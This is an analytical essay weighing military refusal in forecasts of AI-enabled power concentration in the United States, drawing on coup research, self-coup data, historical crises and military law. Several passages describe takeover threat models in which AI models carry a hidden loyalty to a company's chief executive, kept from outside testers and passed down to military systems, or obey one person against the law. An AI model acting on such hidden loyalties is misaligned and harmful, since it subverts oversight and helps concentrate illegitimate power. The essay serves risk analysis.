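# How much weight AI power concentration forecasts should give to US military refusal

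## What the forecasts predict and what refusal could prevent

AI power concentration means that a small group uses artificial intelligence to gain largely unchecked power over a country or the world. Researchers who study it worry mainly about people in command of obedient AI systems, which could do work that used to take thousands of willing helpers. Some of these researchers have estimated the probability that it happens in the United States. One common-sense reason for a low estimate is military refusal, in which soldiers or commanders decline to carry out an order, either openly or by delaying. The US armed forces have more than a million people on active duty, all of whom swear to defend the Constitution, and a would-be dictator would seem to need many of them to cooperate.

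How much weight a forecast should give to military refusal depends on what it predicts. Soldiers can obstruct some ways of taking power, but others don't involve asking soldiers to do anything.

### The event and the published estimates

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the narrowest version of the event. A very small group, perhaps one person, seizes control of a state using AI that beats the top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, hacking and similar work. Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, *Extreme power concentration*, describes a larger outcome, in which a handful of people end up making all the important decisions about the future. A coup in one country, even the most powerful one, would be only a step towards that outcome.

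Researchers disagree about which form of power concentration to worry about, as Hadshar noted in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*. Some mean rule by one person or a few, while others would include thousands of people with unchecked power. Some expect a deliberate grab by a head of state or the head of an AI company, while others expect power to concentrate mostly through economic forces, without anyone planning it. A forecaster who gives 10% for one of these scenarios has not estimated the others.

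Davidson's estimate is the one that most directly concerns the United States. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup there at 10%, called the figure "very made up" and gave no timeframe. In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he again guessed about 10%, over the next 30 years. He would have said about 2% based only on existing political trends, ignoring AI. So most of the risk, as he sees it, comes from AI much stronger than anything available when he spoke. He gave no number when asked about the next five years. He thought the risk was real on that timescale only because AI might soon automate AI research itself. In the scenario he sketched, AI research could be automated after three years, a few people could control superintelligent AI after four,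 and democracy could be lost a year later.

Newer estimates draw on many more people, but they measure different, though related, events. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts anonymously in three rounds in late 2025, showing them each other's reasons between rounds. Power centralization was one of the 24 risks the experts assessed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts about large democracies turning authoritarian. *Prediction markets & many experts think authoritarian capture of the US looks distinctly possible* collects forecasts about American democracy from forecasting sites such as Metaculus, and these forecasts don't refer to AI.

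| Estimate | Event and horizon | Probability | What refusal by US troops could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, in The Cognitive Revolution | AI-enabled coup in the US within 30 years | about 10% | A lot, wherever the plan needs troops |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm from power centralization, worldwide, by late 2030, with no new safeguards | 18.0% (95% interval 12.1 to 24.8) | Little |
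| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Two more of the eight largest democracies turn authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | roughly 25% | Something, if the US is one of the two |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | The US is no longer a democracy by 2030 | 25% | Something, if the process ever comes to force |
| Metaculus, October 2025 | Donald Trump is in power beyond 2028 | 3% | A lot, if he tried to stay by force |

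The 18% covers more than coups, so it doesn't clearly support Davidson's estimate or a higher one. Saeri and colleagues counted as catastrophic more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as authoritarian lock-in. An expert who expects a few dominant AI companies to do great economic damage could answer 18% and still think a coup very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's figure applies only if AI advances quickly. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay at roughly two.

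The gap between the two Metaculus figures, 25% and 3%, suggests that forecasters mostly had in mind a gradual decline under elected leaders, with no president clinging to office, but the questions' criteria are too loose to rely on this inference. The forecasts are also more than a year old. In July 2026, the 568 political scientists surveyed for Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound* still had serious concerns but saw some recovery since the low points of Trump's second term.

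Davidson's 10% is one person's guess, but it is the figure to start from for a judgement about soldiers because it is about the relevant event.

### Three routes to power, and what each asks of soldiers

A military coup is a seizure of power led from within the armed forces. In the AXRP interview, Davidson explains how coups work, following Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Few soldiers want to shoot at their own civilians or at other soldiers, so when a struggle starts, most want to be on the side that is going to win. The plotters therefore try to make everyone believe that the outcome is already settled. They take some important buildings and a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and hope nobody contradicts them. Sometimes they gather the top commanders and tell them that everyone in the room has agreed. If no one objects, each commander has some evidence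 that the others support the coup.

This is why a minority can win a military coup, provided the other soldiers do nothing. Davidson imagines a plotter with a tenth of the forces, facing a much larger share who prefer the existing government. If the soldiers in that larger group cannot find out that they agree with one another, each may go along with what looks like the new order.

In an executive coup, or self-coup, a sitting head of government removes the checks on the office. The leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to give the executive more power. Davidson takes Venezuela as the clearest complete case and Hungary as a recent example of the same erosion. For most of the process, soldiers only have to stand aside. The coup often doesn't happen on a particular day, so there may be no order for anyone to refuse until late in the process, when someone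 has to remove crowds from the streets or officials who defy the leader.

It is also much easier to get a law-abiding officer to stand aside than to help. An officer who would never arrest a senator may regard staying out of a political dispute as a professional duty. Davidson told The Cognitive Revolution that fairly limited military AI might be enough for a takeover, but that the ordinary forces could later take back control. He thought such a plan would therefore probably also need something like a president who supported it and pressed the military not to intervene.

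An AI company could carry out a takeover without soldiers. In Forethought's scenario, a chief executive replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors. Eventually, systems with this loyalty run military equipment, and they act when the chief executive tells them to. Davidson sees serious technical hurdles, because the company would have to keep the loyalty hidden from outside testers, possibly for years, and spread it through hundreds of different military systems that the armed forces and their contractors inspect. By contrast, a president who wants obedient military AI can ask for it in public and claim a legal right to it.

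Power could also become concentrated without anyone giving an order that a soldier could refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists economic concentration alongside military power grabs, because if growth keeps accelerating, a small early lead can widen until one company or country is far larger than the others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described what this might look like: elections continue, biased AI systems run by big technology companies help the parties choose their candidates, voters live well on state handouts, and a few oligarchs settle foreign policy and investment among themselves. In a 2026 survey by the US Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), experts named a milder form of this among their top concerns, that AI companies will gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

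These routes can overlap. A president whose military machines have singular loyalty, meaning that they obey one person even when that breaks the law, could complete an executive coup without any soldier's help. Davidson's 10% also covers coups by companies as well as by presidents, so refusal could not prevent part of that risk.

### What counts as refusal, and where it can happen

Open refusal is the clearest case. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, members of the KGB's Alpha unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building. Everyone involved soon knew that they had refused, which was useful to anyone else who was hesitating.

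Delay is safer than open refusal for the person who does it, and harder to detect. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to the National Assembly carried out their orders as slowly as they could. This can gain hours, which may be enough if a parliament is about to vote. But other units cannot easily tell deliberate delay from ordinary delay, so it does less than open refusal to change what they expect their colleagues to do.

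Resigning leaves the order in place, and the leader may only need to find a successor who will comply. In a civilian example from October 1973, Attorney General Elliot Richardson resigned rather than dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and Robert Bork, as acting attorney general, dismissed the prosecutor that same evening. A resignation can still warn the public.

In active opposition, soldiers use force or position to stop a power grab. Some Soviet tank crews did this in Moscow in 1991 when they turned their vehicles around to guard the parliament they had come to threaten. Active opposition is much harder than refusing to join, because soldiers have to act without orders, or against them, and risk a fight with their own side. Singh's account implies that a coup can survive even when many soldiers don't take part, as long as nobody actively opposes it.

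In the United States, a military order passes through many people before it reaches the soldiers who would carry it out. The president commands the armed forces and gives operational orders through the secretary of defense, whom the Trump administration calls the secretary of war. The secretary passes them to the head of a combatant command, one of the headquarters that direct operations; for most of North America that is Northern Command. From there they usually go to the commander of a task force and then down through brigade, battalion and company. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, advises the president and may relay orders but commands no fighting units. National Guard troops normally answer to their state's governor until the president calls them into federal service, but the Guard in Washington, DC, always answers to the president. Anyone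 along the chain can refuse an order, but a superior can replace them or try to go around them.

### The argument for refusal as a decisive backstop

Suppose a president, or someone with the president's support, tries to take unchecked power. The argument that the armed forces would prevent it has four premises:

1. The power grab depends on soldiers.
2. Enough of them would refuse.
3. They would refuse in time.
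4. Refusal in time would stop it.

The case for the first premise is that a president cannot take full control without physical force. A president can dismiss officials and ignore a judge, but if Congress keeps meeting, governors keep governing and an elected successor arrives to take the oath, somebody has to physically stop them. The political theorist Gene Sharp based his theory of nonviolent resistance on this dependence, arguing that a ruler's power lasts only as long as people obey, including soldiers and police. Forethought starts from the same observation, that even dictators rely on other people to stay in power. A fruit company could once arrange a coup in a poor country, as Davidson recalled on AXRP, but it still needed the military to carry it out.

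Davidson is also the best source for the second premise. He describes US military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and loyal to the Constitution, and considers active help with an executive coup "a really, really tall ask". He adds that they expect the same of one another, which on Singh's theory matters as much as the loyalty itself. Soldiers put themselves in danger by choosing differently from their colleagues during a coup, so where they expect their colleagues to refuse, even an ambitious or frightened officer has a selfish reason to stay loyal. This expectation reinforces itself, and a plotter would have to overturn it in many separate commands at once.

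Defenders of military refusal as a backstop can argue that the chain of command gives officers time to refuse. An order to detain members of Congress, for example, would pass through several headquarters with lawyers on staff before any soldier moved. The people reading it would quickly see that it was illegal. They would not all have to decide at once, because the first commander to refuse publicly would make it safer for the next to do so.

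The fourth premise follows from the way coups succeed. If a plotter relies mainly on a general belief that the coup has already succeeded, one important command that openly refuses can destroy that belief within hours, perhaps without a shot. Even a successful coup can later fail if too few people cooperate. Davidson mentions Ghana, where soldiers took power, governed badly and eventually handed it back amid widespread dissatisfaction. A leader who expects refusal also has little reason to attempt a coup, which would help explain why, as 80,000 Hours observes, mature democracies almost never have them. But the rarity of coups isn't strong evidence that soldiers would refuse. Leaders in these countries may have held back because they believed in the system or could get most of what they wanted legally, and in either case the soldiers' willingness to refuse was never tested.

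In this form, the argument is good, and Davidson accepts much of it for a human army. He does not accept the conclusion, because he thinks a minority can win while the majority stays passive and that AI may eventually remove the need for human soldiers. He already held this opinion of American troops when he gave his 10% estimate, so anyone who starts from that figure and lowers it for refusal may be counting refusal twice.

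The argument fails if any of its four premises is false, however strong the evidence for the others. Even if surveys showed that most troops would refuse an illegal order, for example, the president might not need those troops. The following sections test the premises, beginning with crises in which armies had to choose a side.

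## Learning from past crises in which armies were asked to take sides

Refusal has stopped leaders who had nobody else to send, but it did much less against leaders who could replace the general who refused or find another unit. The broader claim that timely refusal stops a power grab rests on a theory about how soldiers behave during coups and on the record of past crises, and both support only a weaker version of it.

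### Why a willing minority can beat a reluctant majority

Singh (2014), whose theory Davidson draws on, concluded in *Seizing power* that a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Officers can rarely tell who is winning, so they have to guess what other officers will do. Singh drew on detailed studies of ten coups in Ghana, 300 hours of interviews with participants, and a dataset of 471 coup attempts from 1950 to 2000, about half of which failed. According to a War on the Rocks review of the book, he rejected two older explanations, which treat coups either as battles that the stronger side wins or as a kind of violent election that the more popular side wins.

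A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose a president orders the army to close the legislature, and two of the ten brigades near the capital obey. The commanders of the other eight want the legislature to survive, and any three brigades acting together could protect it. For each of these commanders, joining a successful defence is worth 2 points, joining a failed one costs 10 (prison or death), and staying in barracks is worth 0. If a commander thinks that a defence would succeed with probability *p*, the expected value of joining is

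2*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 10,

which is positive only if *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%.

At first, each commander thinks the chances are even. Joining is then worth −4, so all eight stay in barracks. The other two brigades still close the legislature, even though four-fifths of the army has refused to help them.

Now suppose that in the first hour one well-known commander announces on live television that his brigade will protect the legislature, and a second brigade joins him. The remaining six commanders raise their estimate to 90%. Joining is now worth +0.8, so they join too, leaving the president with two brigades against eight. The commanders' guesses about one another have changed, but their political opinions have not. If the president had arrested the first commander before anyone heard him, the others would still have thought the chances were even and stayed in barracks. Going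 first looks like a bad bet, so the first commander must care about the legislature more than these points assume.

In this example, passive refusal would be enough if closing the legislature took three brigades and only two obeyed. The president would fail even if the other eight did nothing. So a forecaster needs to know how much force the plan requires, as well as what share of the army would refuse.

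Singh calls the plotters' bluff that the army already supports them "making a fact", as Australian Outlook notes in its review. He found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often. This makes sense, because a sergeant cannot summon the top commanders and has to start a mutiny and hope that news of it spreads. A sitting president is probably better placed than any general, because the president's orders go through the normal chain of command and most officers will expect their colleagues to follow them.

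The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that Singh gives too much weight to control of information. In Turkey in 2016, soldiers took over the state broadcaster and the coup still failed. But President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel by video call and urged people into the streets, so the plotters had not stopped others from contradicting them. This is stronger evidence against the idea that taking a television station is enough than against the idea that expectations decide coups.

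### How often self-coups succeed

Sitting leaders who attempt self-coups seem to succeed more often than plotters who try to oust a leader. John Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who compile a dataset of coups, reported their figures in Asia Times after South Korea's attempted self-coup in December 2024. They had recorded 46 self-coup attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coups. Most failures happened when military and party elites abandoned the leader.

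A different count gives a much lower success rate for the countries most like the United States. *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) lists 31 self-coup attempts since 1951 in dictatorships, monarchies and democracies. Dictators succeeded in 18 of 21 attempts, but presidents of democracies succeeded in only 2 of 7.

Seven cases are too few to fix a rate, since they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. Four in five is still outside that range, so the two teams are probably counting different events. Chin and Wright include attempts to overturn elections and attacks on other members of the governing elite. Pion-Berlin and colleagues count only coercion against another branch of government, such as a legislature or a court. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) combined eight datasets with new research, found 147 self-coups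 between 1950 and 2022, and reported large disagreements among the existing lists. Neither "four in five" nor "two in seven" is safe to use as a base rate without checking which events it covers.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues also compared nine self-coups in countries that were at least minimally democratic, and concluded that military backing separates success from failure. The three presidents who succeeded in shutting down other branches of government, in Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay, all had the army's support. Of the six who failed, only El Salvador's president had it. So three of the four leaders with military backing succeeded, and none of the five without it did.

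The details of several cases weaken the evidence that refusal is decisive. In Ecuador in 2005, the president tried to remove the supreme court, and Congress voted to depose him a few weeks later. The military withdrew its support only when he refused to leave, after he had legally lost his office. In Gambia, the president who rejected his election defeat in 2016 left after neighbouring countries sent troops. In El Salvador, 50 armed soldiers and police obeyed the president and marched into the legislature with him, but he backed down when the supreme court ruled against him.

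### What happens to rulers when soldiers refuse

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. They recorded whether the security forces defected, counting large-scale breakdowns in carrying out orders but not individual desertions. Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns they analyzed, they reported that defections made success 46 times more likely.

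The figure of 46 comes from a regression that compares full success with failure, and it multiplies the odds of success, not the probability. Leaving partial successes aside, a campaign with a 10% chance of success has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives about 5 to 1, or a probability of 84%. Success becomes about eight times more likely, which is still a huge effect. When Stephan and Chenoweth looked at all campaigns that faced a violent crackdown, including armed ones, the multiplier was only 4.4. About half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large defection.

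Later work has shown that the underlying data are fragile. In *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, Dworschak (2023) reanalysed the dataset used in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book. Historians and journalists tend to overlook peaceful campaigns that fail early, and Dworschak found that adding one such campaign could, on average, overturn the book's main finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. He did not test the effect of defections, but a very large multiplier estimated from 94 campaigns could also change a lot with a few more cases.

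*Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) covers situations closer to the one that matters here. It examines 40 crises between 1946 and 2014 in which a mostly peaceful movement demanded that a dictator step down, the police failed to contain it, and the dictator needed the army. For each crisis, it records whether the army used large-scale violence, refused to, or took power itself.

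| What the army did | Crises | Ruler gone within a year | Democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used large-scale violence for the ruler | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Refused or sided with the protesters | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Staged a coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Rulers kept power for at least a year in 37% of the crises in which the army fought for them and in 13% of those in which it refused. At face value, refusal cut their chance of keeping power that long by about 64%. If success instead means that no democracy followed within three years, the cut is about 73%. These figures are crude estimates of the weight of refusal, which forecasters need: the fraction by which military refusal lowers the chance that an attempted power grab succeeds.

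The evidence for a difference in survival is weaker than the evidence for a difference in democracy. If refusal had no effect, a survival gap at least this large would appear by chance about 12% of the time. Many rulers fell even though their soldiers obeyed. In Poland in 1970, the army and police crushed a shipyard workers' uprising, and the party leader's colleagues then removed him. The regime survived, so a ruler's exit doesn't always end unchecked power.

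Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns make soldiers more likely to shirk, criticise the government or withdraw their support, while desertion and changing sides are more common when the opposition is violent. So if a president faced peaceful crowds, reluctant troops would most likely hold back, as the eight brigades did in the example above. Holding back would help only if the president could not manage without those troops.

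### Five crises compared

The following crises are well known and differ in useful ways. They can help show how refusal worked or why it did not, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how often refusal succeeds.

| Crisis | The order | Who refused, and when | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 1989 | Enter the capital and clear the protesters | One general, about two weeks before the assault | Superiors replaced him, and troops killed hundreds of people |
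| Moscow, 1991 | Occupy the capital, then storm the Russian parliament | Some tank crews on the first day, special forces on the second night | The plotters gave up on the third day |
| Peru, 1992 | Close Congress | No senior commander at the time, a few officers seven months later | The president ruled until 2000 |
| Moscow, 1993 | Take the same parliament building by force | The generals hesitated overnight, and special forces balked in the morning | Tanks shelled the building, and its defenders surrendered that day |
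| Seoul, 2024 | Occupy the National Assembly and remove lawmakers | Several commanders and many soldiers, within about three hours | Lawmakers voted to end martial law, and the president lifted it before dawn |

The two Moscow crises make the most informative pair, because the same special forces unit, Alpha, was reluctant to storm the parliament building both times. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They did very little to "make a fact". They left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free to denounce them from the top of a tank, and state television news showed him doing it. At the plotters' press conference, the hands of the man they had named acting president were visibly shaking. By the second night, any officer they asked to storm the parliament had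 good reason to think others would refuse. When Alpha declined, the plotters had no willing replacement, and the defence minister ordered the troops out the next day.

In September 1993, Yeltsin himself dissolved the parliament by decree. The constitutional court ruled against him, and the army tried to stay neutral for almost two weeks. On 3 October, armed supporters of the parliament attacked the mayor's office and the television centre. Yeltsin went to the defence ministry that night to press the generals to act. The defence minister, Pavel Grachev, wanted the order in writing, and Yeltsin gave it to him. The Alpha unit again resisted an order to storm the parliament building, but this time a few tank crews were willing to fire on it. Members of Alpha then went in and negotiated a surrender. According to the official count, more than 140 people died in the two days of fighting. Two months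 later, voters approved a constitution with a much stronger presidency.

Yeltsin's success in 1993 is an example of bypass, which means getting the needed force without the people who refuse. He didn't have to persuade Alpha's officers before the shelling, because a few tanks could provide that force.

In 1989, Chinese leaders bypassed a refusal in a different way, by replacing the general who refused. Major General Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, one of the most important units near Beijing. In May he refused an order to lead it into the capital under martial law. His superiors removed him, and a court martial later sent him to prison. His army went in under other officers and was among the units that fired on civilians on the night of 3 June. The authorities had kept his refusal out of the news, so other commanders could not take it as a sign that resistance was growing. Croissant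 and colleagues note isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with protesters in Beijing, but no intact unit changed sides. Xu's refusal did little to hinder the leadership because it came early, in private, and from someone they could replace.

President Alberto Fujimori of Peru had hardly any military refusal to bypass when he dissolved Congress in 1992. His party held few seats there, and Congress had resisted the emergency powers he wanted to fight terrorism. When he announced the dissolution on 5 April, the heads of the armed forces publicly supported him, and tanks surrounded the Congress building to keep lawmakers out. An officer who disagreed would have seen a united high command and a public that mostly approved. In November, when most others had adjusted to the new order, a retired general and a group of officers tried to arrest Fujimori and restore the constitution, but he learned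 of the plan and they went to prison.

The attempt in Seoul came closest to the situation imagined by those who expect military refusal to stop a power grab. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024, and a decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The plan included arresting the leaders of both main parties. Elite troops reached the assembly by helicopter after officers responsible for the capital's airspace delayed their flight because nobody would explain its purpose. The head of the special forces later testified that Yoon phoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out, and that he decided not to. A colonel in the capital's garrison testified that he told follow-up troops not to cross the bridge to the assembly. At about 1 a.m., 190 lawmakers, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously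 to end martial law.

Writers disagree about who deserves credit for stopping Yoon. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* concludes that the military's self-restraint was seemingly the only thing that kept him from taking full control. Australian Outlook's *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience* instead emphasises responsive institutions, social media and the courage of citizens. These accounts are compatible, because the vote depended both on soldiers moving too slowly to empty the chamber before a majority arrived and on lawmakers turning up. The soldiers' refusal worked because the assembly could use the hours it gained to issue a lawful decision, which gave every other officer the same reason to stop.

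The assembly's part in the outcome affects how much a forecaster should lower a risk estimate for military refusal. Suppose the forecaster has already lowered it substantially because Congress and the courts would resist. Soldiers' refusal would stop a power grab in some of the same cases in which Congress would meet and vote, so subtracting the full effect of each would count some failed power grabs twice.

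### Did refusal cause the failures?

Soldiers prefer to be on the winning side, so they are more likely to refuse a leader who is already losing. Croissant and colleagues similarly argue that a dictator who has let protests grow until the police cannot cope is already weak, whatever the army does next. Refusal can therefore be a symptom of the ruler's coming defeat as well as a cause.

Comparing how often leaders fail with and without refusal can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 leaders try to seize or keep power. Half are weak and fail 90% of the time, half are strong and fail 30% of the time, and refusal has no effect on these rates. Soldiers refuse to obey 35 of the weak leaders but only 5 of the strong ones. Of the 40 leaders who meet refusal, 33 fail, or 83%. Of the other 60, 27 fail, or 45%. A researcher who had only these totals would wrongly conclude that refusal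 made leaders much more likely to fail.

The studies of protest cannot rule this out. Stephan and Chenoweth counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so an army that changed sides on the last day counts the same as one that refused at the start. They say their design cannot establish causality because it doesn't track the order of events. A better test would compare leaders who looked equally strong the day before their soldiers had to choose, and none of these studies does that.

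Still, reverse causation probably isn't the whole explanation. In Seoul, soldiers began to hold back while Yoon was still commander-in-chief and before the assembly had voted. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters controlled the army, the KGB and the police when the first tank crews changed sides. These leaders were weaker than they looked, but largely because their soldiers would not do what they wanted. The cases show that refusal can cause a power grab to fail, but not how often it does.

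Another problem is that leaders choose when to try. Chin and Wright point out that a president who attempts a self-coup presumably expects to succeed. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis that models coup attempts and their outcomes together, likewise found that the expected chance of success strongly affects whether anyone attempts a coup. Suppose 100 presidents would like to rule without limits. Eighty expect the army to refuse and never try, and 16 of the other 20 succeed. The recorded success rate would be 80%, even though fear of refusal had prevented most of the possible self-coups.

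Most leaders who attempted self-coups had reason to expect the army to obey, so the high success rate of self-coups is weak evidence that armies don't matter. A president who misjudged the army would probably do worse. For the same reason, forecasters should estimate deterrence separately from the effect of refusal. Deterrence reduces the number of attempts, while refusal affects the attempts that leaders make anyway, often because they believe reluctant soldiers can no longer stop them.

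The records also leave out many refusals that failed. General Xu's refusal is famous, but a colonel whose superior quietly replaces him may never appear in any history. Stephan and Chenoweth's definition would exclude him even if he did, because it covers only large-scale breakdowns in obedience. Datasets like theirs describe what happens after refusal has spread widely, so a forecaster who applies their results to the first officer who refuses will overestimate the effect of that refusal.

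### How far the record applies to the United States

Most of these leaders ruled dictatorships or young democracies. Chin and Wright argue that self-coups are rare in long-established democracies because these countries have built up public support and civic habits. Pion-Berlin and colleagues accept that the United States is an older and more consolidated democracy than the others they study. They still think the comparison is fair because American democracy had declined over the previous decade. They classify the January 2021 attack on the Capitol as a failed self-coup without military backing.

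The size and federal structure of the United States make refusal more powerful. Yoon needed to control one building for one night. An American president who wanted unchecked power would eventually have to deal with Congress, the courts and any of the fifty state governments that resisted, each with its own police. A plan that needs many willing units can fail through passive refusal alone, as in the example where the plan needed three brigades and had two. But a very large military also gives a president more units to choose from, and a president could confront opponents at different times.

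Foreign pressure would do less to encourage military refusal in the United States than it has elsewhere. *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* (Grewal 2024) lists refusals that stopped presidential coups in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022. In Brazil, US pressure reportedly convinced the generals not to help Jair Bolsonaro stay in office, but no foreign government has that kind of influence over American generals.

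Grewal's main finding is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on the professionalism of American officers. Weaker armies that stay out of politics are more likely to help a president carry out a self-coup, partly because he can win them over easily and partly because they have learned to obey civilians. Powerful, politicised armies are readier to refuse a president, though they also tend to stage coups of their own. Tunisia's army, for example, shut down parliament on the president's orders in July 2021. A Tunisian general later told Grewal that calling the order unconstitutional would have meant intervening in politics.

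Only half of this explanation fits the American military, which is neither weak nor neglected but does have a habit of obeying civilians. In a gradual executive coup, that habit could lead officers to do nothing for a long time. Croissant and Kuehn (2024), in *Autocratization and the Military*, examined democratic decline in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East since 1991. They found that soldiers often stood by while elected leaders dismantled institutions, and that military resistance rarely helped to halt the process.

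American officers who doubt an order can refer it to the Defense Department's Office of General Counsel, an option the Tunisian general lacked. Grewal recommends that other countries copy this office so that officers do not have to judge the constitution for themselves. An officer with a legal opinion against an order can refuse it without seeming to enter politics, and colleagues who have received the same opinion can expect one another to refuse. This works only if the law clearly forbids the order and the lawyers are willing to say so.

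## Finding which orders American troops are bound to refuse

American military law requires troops to refuse orders in far fewer cases than people often assume. It punishes disobedience, presumes that orders are lawful, and rejects "following orders" as a defense only when a soldier knew that an order was illegal or the illegality was plain. A soldier who correctly believes that an order is unconstitutional can therefore still risk punishment by refusing it.

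### What the oaths and the military code require

All service members swear an oath to the Constitution. Enlisted troops, who make up most of the force, also swear to obey the president and the officers above them, in accordance with regulations and the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the federal statute that defines military crimes. The officers' oath leaves out this promise. In The Bulwark's *What Americans Should Understand About the Military Disobeying Illegal Orders*, retired lieutenant general Mark Hertling argues that the omission is deliberate, because officers are supposed to check that the orders they pass down are lawful. If he is right, forecasters should focus mainly on officers, since enlisted troops will rarely expect to judge an order themselves.

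Under Article 90 of the code, anyone in uniform who deliberately disobeys a superior officer's lawful command still commits a crime. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025), a handbook for lawyers, gives the maximum sentence as five years' confinement in peacetime and death in wartime.

Troops are bound to obey only lawful orders, but the code doesn't define an unlawful one. Dan Maurer, a law professor and former army lawyer, complains about this gap in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* (2026). The official manual for courts-martial instead allows a court to infer that an order is lawful if it concerns a military duty, and a subordinate disobeys it at their own risk. The inference doesn't apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as an order to commit a crime. A military judge decides whether the order was lawful, usually long after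 the event. A soldier's conscience or religion is no excuse for disobeying a lawful order.

Maurer points out that the code also has no separate crime of obeying an unlawful order. Soldiers who carry one out risk punishment only if what they do is itself a crime. Even then, they can plead that they were acting under orders, unless they knew the order was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. An order is manifestly unlawful if such a person would know it was unlawful.

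Few orders are so plainly illegal that troops are bound to refuse them. Lieutenant William Calley, convicted of murdering 22 Vietnamese villagers at My Lai in 1968, said that he had been following orders, but in 1973 an appeals court held that anyone would have recognised such orders as illegal. Maurer gives the recent example of American strikes on suspected drug-smuggling boats in 2025. Most expert commentators think the strikes were illegal, but he doubts that a drone operator could have been expected to know that. An order to kill shipwrecked survivors, though, would be plainly illegal.

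Soldiers who object to a whole deployment have done badly in court. Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia that he considered unlawful. The military's highest court upheld his conviction in 2001 and agreed with the trial judge that the president's decision to send the troops was a political question that a court-martial should not decide. In an earlier case, the same court said that soldiers have a duty to disobey only when the act ordered is a crime and is so far beyond a commander's power "as to admit of no rational doubt". An army could therefore carry out an unconstitutional operation while most of its members had no duty to refuse their own small part.

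### Who bears the risk of a mistake

A soldier has to choose before anyone knows how a judge will classify the order.

| What a judge later decides about the order | If the soldier obeyed | If the soldier refused |
|---|---|---|
| It was lawful | No crime | Prison and discharge are possible |
| It was unlawful, but not obviously | Excused, unless the soldier knew | No crime, but perhaps a trial to prove it |
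| It was manifestly unlawful | No defence for any crime committed | No crime |

Suppose a captain thinks there is a 70% chance that an order is unlawful, but it isn't blatantly so. She runs almost no risk of conviction if she obeys, but a 30% chance of having committed a crime if she refuses. She therefore has a selfish reason to obey an order that she thinks is probably illegal. Her incentive reverses only when the illegality is plain.

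The people who decide whether to prosecute a service member who refuses an order may include those who gave it. For this reason, the *Fact Sheet* from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, recommends trying refusal cases outside the chain of command.

Refusing together can be more dangerous than refusing alone. Soldiers who refuse orders together, intending to override lawful military authority, are guilty of mutiny, which can carry the death penalty even in peacetime. Failing to report a mutiny is also a crime. Commanders who jointly refuse an unlawful order are not mutineers, but like anyone who refuses alone, they depend on a judge agreeing that the order was unlawful. This makes it risky for reluctant commanders, like those in the example of ten brigades, to find out in private whether others would join them. A commander who refuses alone and in public can let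 the others know of the refusal without conspiring with them.

The most senior commanders face less legal risk if they refuse an order, because Article 90 covers commands from superior commissioned officers, and the president and the secretary of defense are civilians. According to a Lawfare article, the military justice system has only limited ways to deal with a senior officer who directly disobeys either of them. But the president can dismiss that officer. If the successor passes the order on, subordinates receive it from a general, and Article 90 applies to them in full.

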